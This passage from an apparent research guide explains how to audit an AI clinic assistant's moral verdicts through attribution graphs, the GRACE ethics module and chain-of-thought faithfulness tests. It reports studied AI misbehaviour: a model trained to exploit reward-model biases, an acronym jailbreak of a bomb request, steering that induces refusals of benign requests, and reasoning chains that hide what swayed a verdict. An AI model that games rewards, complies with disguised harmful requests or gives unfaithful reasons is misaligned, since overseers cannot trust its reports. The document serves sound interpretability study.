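where *a*(*s*) is the source's activation and *w*(*s*→*t*) is how much each unit of it adds to the target. These effects simply add up, because the program has fixed everything that would make them interact.

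Suppose the clinic's assistant has a feature for reporting danger to staff. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the reporting feature receives 3.0 from a feature for danger to life, −0.5 from a feature for requests for secrecy and 0.5 from an error node, for a total of 3.0. The output "alert" then receives 3.0 from the reporting feature and 1.0 directly from the danger feature.

A real graph is far larger. Roughly a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune the graph, the program ignores the signs of the edges, rescales each node's incoming edges so that they add up to 1, and sums the influence along every path:

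*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

Here *A* is the table of rescaled edges and *I* is the identity matrix. In the example, a quarter of the input to "alert" comes directly from danger and three quarters from the reporting feature, which gets three quarters of its input from danger. The influence of danger is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.81. The reporting feature scores 0.75, while the secrecy feature and the error node score 0.09 each.

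The program keeps the highest-scoring nodes until they account for a chosen share of the total influence. The danger and reporting features together account for 89%, so a threshold of 80% removes the secrecy feature. An auditor who saw only the pruned graph might conclude that the assistant had ignored the patient's request, when the request had counted against the alert. The graph can also omit the losing answer, depending on how output tokens are selected. *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models* (Jin and Harrasse) describes a rule that includes the most likely tokens until they cover 95% of the probability. If "alert" has a probability of 97%, the graph has no node for "keep".

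A looser threshold keeps more of the graph, which then takes longer to read. For one of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts, a threshold of 0.95 left 236 nodes and the default of 0.8 left 55. The completeness score, which measures how much of the important nodes' input the remaining graph accounts for, was 0.87 at the looser threshold and 0.70 at the default.

Someone then has to label the remaining features, using the passages that activate them and the tokens they promote. They also have to group features that play the same role. Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, and no automatic grouping method met all their needs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate more of the grouping. Until such methods are reliable, two auditors could draw noticeably different diagrams from the same graph.

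### Checking the graph in the original model

A graph describes the substitute, so the auditor has to test it by changing features in the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

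In the clinic example, suppressing the danger feature should weaken the reporting feature and make "alert" less likely, while suppressing the secrecy feature should make "alert" more likely. The auditor should give most weight to changes in the answer itself, because the researchers' technique holds part of the network at preset values during an intervention, so some of the predicted changes in features follow automatically. Lindsey and colleagues also consider the effect on the output the most important check.

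Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72, across many pairs of features, between the influence the graph predicted and the effect of removing the earlier feature. The predictions were better over short distances. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the copy and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

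Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they say, they explained only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The one-quarter figure is their impression and does not measure how often the method would work on moral questions.

### What the graph leaves out

Because the program fixes the attention patterns, the graph can show what information a head moved but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended and gave it three lettered options. The graph for its answer, "B", mostly led back to a feature that marks the text after "(B)" as the correct option. It didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. An auditor who offers the clinic's assistant "(A) alert" and "(B) keep" could get an equally uninformative graph. Newer tools address this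 gap, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, now lists graphs from the OpenMOSS group that also trace attention.

Error nodes also leave gaps in the trace. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the error can be much worse on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the refusal of a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Error nodes have no inputs, so the trace could not go back any further. A distressed patient's misspelled message might cause the same problem.

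The standard graph also includes only active features. If the assistant keeps the secret, the auditor will want to know why the reporting feature stayed inactive, but that feature will not appear in the graph. The auditor can trace a similar message that does trigger an alert and look for features active in only one of the two graphs.

Even that comparison can mislead, because features are often narrower than the concepts an auditor has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Prompts about two patients in equal danger might likewise activate different danger features.

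### A refusal, node by node

There seems to be no published attribution graph of a moral dilemma. Dasdan and colleagues ranked the neurons active on trolley problems but did not trace connections between them. Liga and colleagues located attention heads that affect moral answers in 14 open models by using patching on many pairs of short phrases. This method identifies components for a type of question but does not trace one answer.

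*Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) found a circuit for moral choices in a tiny two-layer transformer trained on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. Removing the circuit, which contained 45 of the 256 neurons in one MLP block, lowered the model's accuracy only from 92.1% to 90.8%. The model also cannot process a patient's message, since it was not built for language.

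The closest published case in a language model is a refusal by Claude 3.5 Haiku. A refusal involves a judgement that a request is harmful, although it need not weigh one obligation against another. When a user asked how to make a bomb, the reply began "I do not provide instructions". Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "I", with which the model usually begins its refusals. Their graph has five steps:

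1. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and other weapons.
2. These features and the word "make" activate features for making a bomb.
3. The features for making a bomb activate others for requests about dangerous weapons.
4. Those features, together with features for requests in a conversation between a person and an assistant, activate a group for harmful requests and refusals.
5. This group makes "I" more likely as the first word of the reply.

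According to this graph, the refusal depends on more than the word "bomb". But every step concerns the kind of request, and none represents the people a bomb might hurt. The model could have learned a rule against such requests without weighing the consequences. The published graph isn't enough to tell, because it is simplified and a missing consideration could be in an error node or a pruned feature.

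A related experiment supports part of the path. The researchers hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a phrase and asked the model to put the letters together and explain how to make one. The model wrote the word and began to comply before refusing. When the researchers activated a feature for making a bomb right after the word, the features for harmful requests became active and the model could refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general never made refusal the most likely outcome. However, the successful intervention set the feature to ten times the level it reached later in the same reply, so it shows what the feature can do at an artificially high strength.

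Lindsey and colleagues also looked for features that recur in refusals. They found several dozen that were consistently influential across 200 harmful prompts, and features for particular dangers fed into more general features for harmful requests. They suggest that a model learns about separate kinds of harm from ordinary text, and that finetuning then connects them to refusal. In support, they note that transcoders trained only on ordinary text had very few refusal features. This is weak evidence, because such text contains few refusals for a transcoder to learn from.

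Another of their graphs is useful for the clinic because it concerns advice to contact the authorities. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score replies during training. One supposed bias was towards replies that told users to call 9-1-1 whenever the conversation touched on law. When asked for the top law schools, the model listed five and then reminded the user to call 9-1-1 if they witnessed a crime.

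In the graph, features for a conversation with an assistant activated features for reward-model biases. Together with features for law, these activated features for adding a remark, reporting to the authorities and voting, which another bias favoured. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the bias features, the share of replies that mentioned 9-1-1 fell from 42% to 6%, in samples of 50 replies. Similarly, the clinic's assistant might alert staff because training rewarded alerts, while the patient's danger had little effect on its decision.

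Auditors can run similar tests on open models. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* used sparse autoencoder features to make Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, refuse requests it normally accepts. Adding a feature for infectious disease made it refuse a request about a laboratory experiment, on the grounds that the experiment might create a dangerous pathogen.

### Choosing an open tool

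Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) introduced *circuit-tracer*, a library that combines tasks previously spread across several tools. According to its documentation, the library can compute a graph, display it in a browser, and set features to chosen values to show how the output changes. On Neuronpedia, a user can type a prompt and receive a graph within seconds. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* describes graphs for two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, and Neuronpedia later added Qwen3 4B. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia.

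TransformerLens and NNsight are programming libraries for reading and changing activations, and SAELens is for training and using sparse autoencoders. Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) built *LM Transparency Tool*, an earlier browser interface that traces an answer back to attention heads and neurons. To interpret these components, it lists the words they promote rather than using a dictionary of features. They say its tracing method is about 100 times faster than typical patching.

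| Tool | Input | Output | Access required | Interventions | State of maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| circuit-tracer with Neuronpedia | Prompt, model and matching transcoders | Attribution graph that users can prune, label and share | Open weights, or only a browser for models on the website | Yes, on features | Active: gained support for another type of transcoder in 2026 |
| TransformerLens | Text and a supported model | Activations of blocks and attention heads | Weights | Yes, through the user's code | Unconfirmed |
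| NNsight | Text, model and code that selects internal values | The selected values | Weights, or a server that hosts the model | Yes, through the user's code | Unconfirmed |
| SAELens | A model's activations, or a trained SAE | A new SAE, or feature strengths | Weights | Yes, with code that puts changed features back into the model | Active: gained a benchmark in 2026 |
| LM Transparency Tool | Sentence and a supported model | Graph of important attention heads and MLP blocks | Weights | None described | Historical: 2024 release for GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2; current support unconfirmed |

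Circuit-tracer is the obvious choice for a first look at one answer if somebody has trained transcoders for the model. If the clinic's assistant uses an open model without them, the auditor would have to train them, which is possible with Jin and Harrasse's open library, CLT-Forge. On eight graphics processors, it can train a cross-layer transcoder with 1.5 million features for Llama 3.2 1B, a model much smaller than most clinics would want to use. An auditor without such resources can still use TransformerLens or NNsight for patching, after checking that the current release supports the model.

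### Recording a trace that someone else can repeat

A picture of the final graph is not enough for another person to repeat the work. The auditor should record the following:

- The exact version of the model's weights, including whether they are the pretrained or finetuned ones, and the numerical precision of the calculation.
- The full text that the model processed, including the clinic's instructions, the conversation formatting and any part of the reply before the traced token. Formatting alone can matter a great deal. In the model with the hidden goal, one feature for reward-model biases was active on all 100 test messages in conversation format but on only one of them without it.
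- The output token from which the trace starts, and any alternatives in the graph.
- The sampling settings, including the temperature (which controls the randomness of replies), the random seed and the number of runs. They do not affect the graph of a fixed text, but another auditor needs them to reproduce the reply and see how often the assistant gives the same verdict.
- The feature dictionary, meaning the exact set of transcoders or SAEs. For example, Hanna and Piotrowski, in *Circuit Tracer Transcoders*, offer one under the identifier "GEMMA-2-2B @ 0-clt-hp". Feature 500 in one dictionary has no connection with feature 500 in another.
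- The software version and the pruning thresholds for nodes and edges, preferably with a copy of the unpruned graph.
- The identifying number, label and group of each feature, with the passages that support the label and the name of the person or program that wrote it.
- Each intervention's features, strength and layers, and whether the attention patterns could change.

Holding attention patterns fixed during an intervention can reverse the result. In the experiment with the hidden word, the model began its refusal with "However" at the start of a new sentence. Lindsey and colleagues set the features for new sentences to zero. With fixed attention patterns, the model mostly refused directly, without the "However". When the patterns could change, it continued to comply.

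Studies that use automatic labels need to record how the labels were made. Dasdan and colleagues used groups of neurons from Transluce. Its program shortens each neuron's description with GPT-4o-mini, converts it into a vector with another OpenAI model, and groups the vectors using a distance threshold of 0.6. GPT-4o-mini then writes a title for each group, but nobody tests the titles against the neurons' activations. A change to any of these steps could change the titles even if the model under study stayed the same. Dasdan and colleagues had also collected data on 17 of their prompts with an earlier version of their pipeline, and they reported those results separately from the main data.

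Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. Liga and colleagues likewise wrote down how they would interpret each possible outcome before testing any model on their new phrases. They also released the phrases, human ratings, code, trained dictionaries and results, so others could repeat most of the analysis.

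### Closed models

These tools cannot trace a model whose developer provides only replies, or replies with word probabilities. Training a transcoder requires the model's activations, computing the edges requires its weights, and checking the graph requires changing its internal state. Outsiders can browse the graphs Anthropic published for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they cannot trace a new message or repeat the interventions.

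If the clinic's assistant uses a closed model, the auditor could trace an open model on the same message and use the graph to choose which facts to vary when testing the assistant. Direct evidence about the assistant would require the developer to run the trace or give the auditor access to the closed model's internals. If the developer runs it, the auditor should choose the messages and interventions and receive the full record, including traces that led nowhere. Otherwise the developer could present only its clearest graphs, and the auditor could not tell how often the method had failed.

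## Building systems with a separate ethics module

Researchers use probes, interventions and attribution graphs to explain a verdict that a model has already produced. A developer could instead give the clinic's assistant an ethics module and let the language model choose only among the actions the module permits. If the module uses explicit rules, the clinic's staff can read, dispute and correct them.

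The best argument for this design is that the module's explanations are faithful by construction. If the module permits an alert because a rule about danger outranks a rule about privacy, it computed the permission from those rules and their ranking, so an auditor does not have to check whether the explanation matches some hidden process. The clinic can also work out how the module would treat a case before any patient presents it. Corrections are more predictable too, because the clinic can trace the effects of editing one rule. Retraining a language model to stop it reacting to the phrase "harm myself" might change its replies to other patients in unintended ways.

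Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) make this case in detail in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*. They object to what they call flattening, in which a single function both pursues the system's goal and keeps it within moral limits. The reasons for a flattened system's decisions are hard to find, and its moral limits may fail in unfamiliar situations. People affected by a decision have nothing specific to dispute, and testers have to examine the whole system at once.

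Older designs avoid some of these problems by using fixed rules, but someone has to write rules for every situation in advance. Systems that learn from examples adapt more easily but are harder to inspect. GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt) is meant to combine the advantages of both. It starts with a few explicit rules and adds more from human feedback.

### Three modules and a Moral Advisor

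GRACE has three modules, which act in sequence:

- The **Moral Module** is the ethics module. It identifies the morally relevant facts in a situation and applies its rules to work out what is permitted.
- The **Decision-Making Module** contains the original AI system, such as the clinic's language model. It proposes whichever permitted action best serves the system's purpose.
- The **Guard** checks the proposal before anything happens. It can block the action, ask for another proposal or suggest an alternative.

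With *o* for the current observation, such as the patient's message, the three steps are:

permitted = Moral Module(*o*)

proposal = Decision-Making Module(permitted, *o*)

action = Guard(proposal, permitted, *o*)

The Moral Advisor is outside the system and comments on its behaviour in particular cases. The Advisor might be one person, an expert committee or a set of norms that emerged from public deliberation. If an action was wrong, the Advisor's feedback covers what the system did, what kind of action it should have taken, and why.

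The rules apply to kinds of action because, as Jahn and colleagues point out, people have reasons to respect privacy but no reasons to generate a particular sequence of tokens. A primitive action, such as dialling a number, is one the system can perform directly. A macro action is a series of primitive actions together with the situations they lead to. The Moral Module permits or rules out types of macro action, such as "report the risk of harm", so the Guard has to determine whether dialling a certain number counts as reporting the risk.

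The Moral Module must use explicit, formal reasoning, but the Decision-Making Module can have almost any design. A clinic that rents a closed model could therefore write, read and change the moral rules itself without access to the model's weights.

### Reasons as default rules

The Moral Module uses a form of default logic developed by the philosopher John Horty. A default rule links a fact to a kind of action that the fact counts in favour of, and the rule holds unless a stronger reason opposes it. In GRACE, a set of such rules forms part of a reason theory:

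⟨*R*, *D*, <⟩

*R* contains the kinds of fact that can be reasons, *D* contains the default rules, and < ranks some rules above others. The ranking may leave some pairs of rules unordered.

To reach a decision, the module first looks for facts in the situation that match its rules. It then fills in the details, so a general rule about sensitive data becomes a rule about this patient's location. Next, it looks for rules whose conclusions cannot both be carried out. If one rule ranks higher, it overrides the other. If neither does, the module permits either course.

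A default rule that is overridden in one case stays in the theory and can decide the next. Absolute prohibitions, by contrast, would contradict each other whenever two of them applied to incompatible actions.

### A therapy assistant learns to report danger

Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with TherapAI, an imaginary therapy assistant based on a language model. (They add that they do not endorse a hasty use of AI in psychotherapy.) The case is close to the clinic's. TherapAI starts with two rules:

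privacy rule: sensitive data(*X*) → protect *X*

wish rule: patient's explicit wish(*X*) → follow *X*

The wish rule ranks higher, so a patient who asks the assistant to share his records can have them shared.

A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The privacy rule applies because his location is sensitive. Since he has not asked for anything, the wish rule is not triggered. The Moral Module permits only actions that protect his location, so the Decision-Making Module cannot send help to the park and does nothing. The Guard detects no disclosure and allows the inaction.

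The Moral Advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The Moral Module checks its theory, finds no such rule and adds one:

reporting rule: foreseeable harm(*X*) → report *X*

It also ranks the new reporting rule above every rule that applied in the criticised case. Only the privacy rule applied there, so the reporting rule now outranks the privacy rule but is not ranked against the wish rule.

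Another message repeats the plan and adds a request not to intervene. All three rules apply. The reporting rule overrides the privacy rule, since an effective report has to include the location. But the reporting rule conflicts with the wish rule, and neither is ranked above the other. The Moral Module therefore permits two incompatible courses of action.

| Patient's message | Rules that apply | What the module permits |
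|---|---|---|
| Plan to hurt himself, before the feedback | Privacy | Protecting his location |
| The same message, after the feedback | Privacy, reporting | Reporting the risk |
| The plan and a request not to intervene | Privacy, wish, reporting | Reporting the risk or following his wish |

In the example, the Decision-Making Module chooses to call to report the danger because this fits its purpose of providing therapy. The Guard then checks the number and might reject the call if it would not reach an emergency service.

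The first step makes the original rules look more restrictive than they are. TherapAI could have protected the patient's location and still asked him to call an emergency line or kept him talking. The Moral Module also permitted these responses, so the Decision-Making Module was partly responsible for the failure to respond. The feedback corrects the rules but does not address the Decision-Making Module's part in the failure.

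### The hardest case is the least explained

The last conflict is almost the same as the running case, in which the patient asks the assistant to tell nobody. GRACE can fully explain why the privacy rule was overridden. But the most important decision is whether to alert the staff against the patient's wishes, and there GRACE can show only that both options were permitted, which doesn't explain why the assistant sent the alert. To find out, an auditor would have to examine the Decision-Making Module with the same probes and interventions as before.

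Jahn and colleagues present the open choice as an advantage. Unlike a short list of rules, a neural network can estimate how likely the patient is to harm himself and whether an intervention would succeed. The Moral Advisor also keeps the final say and can correct the rules after an unwelcome choice. These are good reasons to let a network inform the decision, but they do not make its choice easier to explain. If the network writes out its estimates, they are again stated reasoning, which may not match what produced the choice.

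If the Advisor ranked the reporting rule above the wish rule, the module would require an alert in the running case and could fully explain that decision. But the ranking would apply to every foreseeable harm and every wish. If another patient told the assistant that he drank heavily and asked it not to tell anyone, the module would require a report about him too.

An Advisor who thought this was wrong would want the opposite ranking for that patient, but two rules cannot each outrank the other. Dividing foreseeable harms into immediate risks to life and all other harms resolves the conflict. The rules would then give the right answer in both cases, as long as something correctly identified the immediate risks. The difficult judgement would be deciding which facts the rules apply to, instead of choosing between the rules.

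The system could instead refer unresolved conflicts to a person, which would work well in many settings. This is awkward in the clinic, because asking a staff member whether to disclose what a patient said in confidence already discloses it. The Advisor's routine supervision raises the same problem if it involves reading real conversations. The clinic could reduce this problem by having Advisors work through invented cases before the assistant is used with patients.

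Another problem with the example is that once the reporting rule overrides the privacy rule, the permitted set contains nothing about protecting the patient's location. The Guard requires a proposed action to fit some permitted type, so it would allow both an alert to a single nurse and one to the whole clinic. Most people would say that a duty of confidentiality still counts after it is overridden, and that the assistant should disclose no more than the emergency requires. A further rule could add this limit, which the ranking does not provide.

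### Turning a message into facts

Default rules operate on facts such as "foreseeable harm", which have to be inferred from what a patient writes. The therapy example avoids this step because the message states the plan explicitly and the Moral Module's internal state already contains the relevant facts when the reasoning starts. A real patient might instead write "you won't have to put up with me after tonight". Some component must decide whether this expresses a plan for self-harm, and for free text that component would probably be a neural network.

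If the network fails to detect the danger, the reporting rule does not apply and the assistant stays silent. The module's explanation would still describe its reasoning accurately, but that reasoning would start from a false picture of the case. The feedback procedure in the example would not help much, because the Moral Module would already have a reporting rule with the right priority when the Advisor objected. The mistake would be in the network's interpretation of the message, and the example describes no way to correct that.

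The Guard has a similar difficulty. It can easily check whether a telephone number belongs to an emergency service, but a reply in ordinary prose may be hard to classify. For example, if the patient has asked the assistant not to intervene, it is unclear whether "please talk to your sister before you decide anything" respects his wish. Jahn and colleagues accept that such checks may be probabilistic at best. They allow neural components to interpret observations for the Guard but keep its core symbolic and formal.

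This weakens the claim of transparency, but a separate module still has an advantage. "Does this message express a plan for self-harm?" is a narrower question than "What should the assistant do?", and people can agree more often on the answer. The clinic could test the interpreting network on labelled messages and measure how often it misses danger or raises false alarms. If the assistant made a mistake, the record of extracted facts would help an auditor see whether the network had misread the message or the rules had failed, which can be hard to tell in a single language model.

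### Results from a simulated bridge

GRACE's published demonstration consists of the therapy scenarios, which are thought experiments. Jahn and colleagues also cite two programs that team member Lisa Dargasz released in January 2026. One applies the approach to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties, and the other applies it to language models. The team says these programs show that the approach is feasible, but reports no measurements from either.

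In the proceedings version, published in July 2026, Jahn and colleagues describe a full implementation as still in development. They plan to measure how much the moral rules slow the system down or make it worse at its task, and how reliably it obeys them in new situations. They also plan to study whether real overseers can give usable feedback and how good the justifications are. These are the right things to test, and the argument for GRACE depends heavily on the last two.

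Experiments on an earlier version give some idea of what to expect. Baum, Dargasz and Jahn (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, proposed a module that turns moral reasons into a shield, a filter that blocks impermissible actions during reinforcement learning. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built and tested such a system in a small simulated world. Her experiments used a delivery agent rather than a language model, but they tested the same combination of ranked rules and learned behaviour.

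The agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. It can push people off the bridge by colliding with them, and other people may fall into the water and drown. The agent learned two rules from a program acting as the moral judge. One was against pushing people, and the other, which ranked higher, was to rescue them. Separate neural networks learned to deliver the package, to rescue people and to predict which moves would push someone.

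Over 1,000 runs, the agent always delivered the package. Someone fell into the water in 631 runs, and the agent rescued someone every time. It also pushed someone off the bridge in all 44 runs where the two rules conflicted, and in no others, so it did what its rules prescribed.

A rival system showed that the pushes were unnecessary. It was a single network with no rules, trained on a combined reward for deliveries, rescues and not pushing anyone. It also completed every delivery and made a rescue in all 874 runs in which someone needed one, but it pushed nobody. In this world, an agent could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time. The rival learned to wait, while the rule-based agent handed control to a rescue network that took the fastest route. As with the overridden privacy rule, the ranking set which duty came first but gave the agent no incentive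 to find a way to meet both.

(The higher number of rescues is less impressive than it looks. The rival had learned where people would fall in and waited there, while the rule-based agent often delivered its package before anyone fell.)

Dargasz then made the world less predictable. She started each of 1,000 runs in the conflict and gave a collision a 50% chance of pushing the person off. When the drowning person had a 10% chance of dying at each step, the agent made 761 rescues and pushed someone in 456 runs. At 30%, it made 413 rescues and pushed someone in 450 runs. The agent's priorities stayed the same because its rules contained nothing about probabilities.

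Dargasz defends the ranking by arguing that the judge did not know these probabilities and that ignoring such details helps the rules carry over to new settings. She concedes that the last result may make people resent the ranking. The clinic would have a stronger reason to object, because its staff often know something about the odds. If a patient explained that an alert would probably make the harm more likely, a module that ranked reporting first would still require the alert unless someone had written a rule for this situation.

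### When the rules are right and the networks are wrong

The bridge world also shows that an intact rule can fail because of the networks that apply it. In one test with two bridges, a person always stood on the left one, and the agent learned to use the right one. Dargasz then moved the person to the right bridge without retraining anything. The agent pushed the person off 438 times in 1,000 runs and detected no conflict. It still had the rule against pushing, but the network that predicted dangerous moves had not learned to recognise danger on the right bridge.

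Retraining that network stopped the pushing, but the agent then reached its destination in only 586 runs, because its delivery network kept directing it to the blocked bridge. The agent recovered only after Dargasz retrained the delivery network as well. In another test, she moved the place where people fell into the water, and the agent made only 99 rescues although someone fell in during 396 runs. Replacing the rescue network was enough to fix this. She reports 417 rescues afterwards but again gives 396 runs with a fall, so the exact success rate is unclear. The modular design made repairs smaller, since the rival would have needed retraining from scratch, but someone still had to work out which modules depended on each other.

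A subtler mismatch was in what the rules meant. The judge treated any movement on an occupied bridge as a violation, while the network had learned only to avoid collisions. The judge required the agent to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but the network went to whoever was closest. In both cases, the judge kept sending corrections even though the agent's written rules matched the judge's. At the clinic, a nurse and a neural network could similarly have the same rule, "report the risk", but differ on whether a note in the patient's file is enough.

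### Delphi and a graph of constraints

Delphi, introduced in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), gets its moral content from examples, whereas GRACE uses rules that people can read. Delphi's developers trained a language model on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations to respond to a description of an action with a verdict such as "it's bad". Jahn and colleagues credit Delphi with high accuracy but cite its systematic biases.

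The training examples were also open to criticism. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that many of Delphi's judgements are not moral ones. Delphi called drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", which is medical advice, and its verdict that a Mormon shouldn't drink coffee presumably reflects a religious rule. If Delphi said "it's bad" to break the patient's confidence, the verdict might therefore concern ethics, professional rules or prudence, and the answer would not show which.

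In 2025, Jiang and colleagues reported on a hybrid that combines Delphi with symbolic moral reasoning. According to Jahn and colleagues, the hybrid was more consistent than Delphi alone, more robust on scenarios designed to mislead it, and easier to interpret because it used constraint graphs, which link judgements that have to fit together.

A simple version for the clinic, with invented numbers, might start with three judgements from a neural network. The network assigns 95% confidence to the claim that standing by while someone dies is wrong, 80% to the claim that keeping this secret would mean standing by, and 60% to the claim that keeping the secret is acceptable. These claims cannot all be true. A program that rejects the claim with the lowest confidence would conclude that keeping the secret is wrong, and an auditor could see which claims it kept and which it rejected.

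Such a graph can reveal a contradiction that a single verdict would hide. But consistency is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because biased judgements can be consistent with one another. If the network had learned to underestimate the danger to some patients, it might confidently reject the claim that silence means standing by. The graph would then contain no contradiction and support keeping the secret. A nurse could dispute a particular judgement in the graph, just as she can dispute a written rule in GRACE. But to find out why the network made that judgement, she would need the methods used to examine ordinary models.

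### A moral model small enough to examine

Another option is to make the model that judges the case small enough for researchers to study in full. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* does this with its two-layer Moral Machine transformer, which has about 104,000 parameters. The model predicted people's choices with 77.1% accuracy on scenarios it had not been trained on. A version with three layers and twice as many attention heads reached only 77.5%.

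The model receives each side of the dilemma as a list of 23 entries. Most are kinds of character, such as doctor, criminal or child, and a few are circumstances, such as the crossing signal. The model turns each entry into a vector of 64 numbers, with 32 representing the kind of character, 16 the count and 16 the side. A summary token collects information from both lists, and the model converts the token's final vector into a probability of preferring one side.

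The order of the two groups should not affect the result, but with the trained network it may. The researchers therefore run each dilemma in both orders and average the results. If the network gives group B a probability of 0.70 when B comes second and 0.60 when B comes first, the final probability is 0.65. Averaging removes the effect of order completely, which is much harder to do for a language model reading a patient's message.

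To estimate how much each character matters, the researchers generated 20,000 artificial dilemmas and compared the model's preferences with and without the character, adjusting for group size. The presence of a pregnant woman raised the probability of favouring her side by 0.12, and a child in a stroller by 0.11. A criminal lowered it by 0.10, an old woman by 0.06 and a homeless person by 0.04.

*Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* describes this as a hierarchy of moral worth independent of utilitarian considerations. The data do not establish that independence, since a utilitarian might also favour children because they have more years to live. But the estimates do show that being homeless or old counted against a person, which the clinic would want to know about any system it used.

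The findings about where these preferences arise are weaker. The researchers scored each attention head by how much its attention varied and how closely that variation correlated with a preference. Preferences about criminals were associated with the first layer, and preferences between humans and animals with the second. They suggest altering one head to correct the bias against criminals, but their evidence is only correlational and they do not report testing the correction.

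In the earlier test of a circuit of 45 neurons, accuracy measured agreement with labels derived from the network's own choices, not agreement with people. The researchers used those choices to give every character a weight, then labelled each dilemma according to which side had the larger total. The full network agreed with these labels 92.1% of the time, while always giving the more common label would have scored 77.7%. Removing the circuit lowered accuracy by only about a twelfth of the network's advantage over that simple strategy. The weights look like a better explanation than the circuit, because a table of 23 numbers, which a nurse could read in a minute, reproduces most of the network's verdicts.

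The fixed input format makes this kind of analysis possible, but it also limits what the model can take as input. The researchers openly assume that moral decisions depend on who is affected, how many people there are and which side they are on. The format has no entry for a promise, a patient's consent or the chance that an alert will backfire. To use such a model in the clinic, developers would have to design entries for these considerations, collect people's choices on thousands of cases, and find a way to convert each message into the new format. If that conversion left out the patient's request for secrecy, the request could not affect the model's decision, and no analysis of its 104,000 parameters would reveal the omission.

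## Whether stated reasons match what produces the verdict

GRACE's ethics module leaves its hardest choice to a language model, whose written reasons may be the only available account of that choice. Some auditors treat a model's chain of thought as evidence of how it reached its verdict, because the written steps become part of its input. Critics treat the chain as text that the model produces alongside the verdict, in the style of the moral arguments in its training data. Either view could be right about a particular chain. The clinic's assistant might reach its verdict for one patient by comparing two risks in writing, then base its verdict for the next on the phrase "harm myself" and still write an equally sensible argument.

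### How to test a stated reason

The most common test plants a hint. Researchers put the same question to a model with and without a hint that favours one answer, and select the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain should mention it:

acknowledgement rate = switches whose chain acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

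In the clinic, the auditor could add a line to the patient's record: "Previous reviewer's decision: keep confidential." Suppose this changes the verdict from "alert" to "keep" in 30 of 100 cases, and the assistant acknowledges the reviewer's influence in its chain in 12 of those 30, an acknowledgement rate of 40%. In the other 18 cases, the assistant may write about trust and autonomy, and a nurse who read the chain would think these had decided the verdict.

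The rate can be too low or too high. Replies vary, so the assistant might have switched in five of the 30 cases even without the reviewer, and omitting the reviewer from those chains would wrongly count as failing to acknowledge an influence. A chain might also mention the reviewer in passing but attribute the verdict to something else, and a lenient grader would count that as an acknowledgement.

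Other tests edit the chain. The auditor can cut it short and ask for the verdict immediately, which researchers call early answering. With invented numbers, two assistants might give these probabilities of "alert":

| Share of the chain kept | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| Half | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Assistant A would have alerted the staff without writing anything, while assistant B needs its chain. The auditor can also insert a mistake, such as "the patient has since withdrawn his threat", and check whether the verdict changes to match. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes removing text, which tests whether a model needs its chain, from inserting a mistake, which tests whether the chain constrains what comes next.

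Neither method measures faithfulness directly. Assistant A may have decided on an alert immediately and then listed exactly the considerations that led to that decision. Assistant B's verdict depends on its chain of thought, but the reviewer's note could have influenced that chain without being mentioned in it.

A stated reason also implies predictions. If the assistant writes that it alerted the staff because the patient named a method, it should be less inclined to alert them when he names none. The auditor can show the explanation to people who have not seen the other verdicts and ask them to predict what the assistant does in changed cases. A second group should predict the same cases without the explanation, because people can get many of them right by common sense alone. The changed cases must also distinguish the stated reason from other possible causes, such as a reaction to the phrase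 "harm myself".

### What the hint tests have found

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that features of a prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, could sway a model's answer without appearing in its chain of thought. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut short and corrupted the chains of thought of Claude models, and found that how much this changed the answers varied greatly between tasks.

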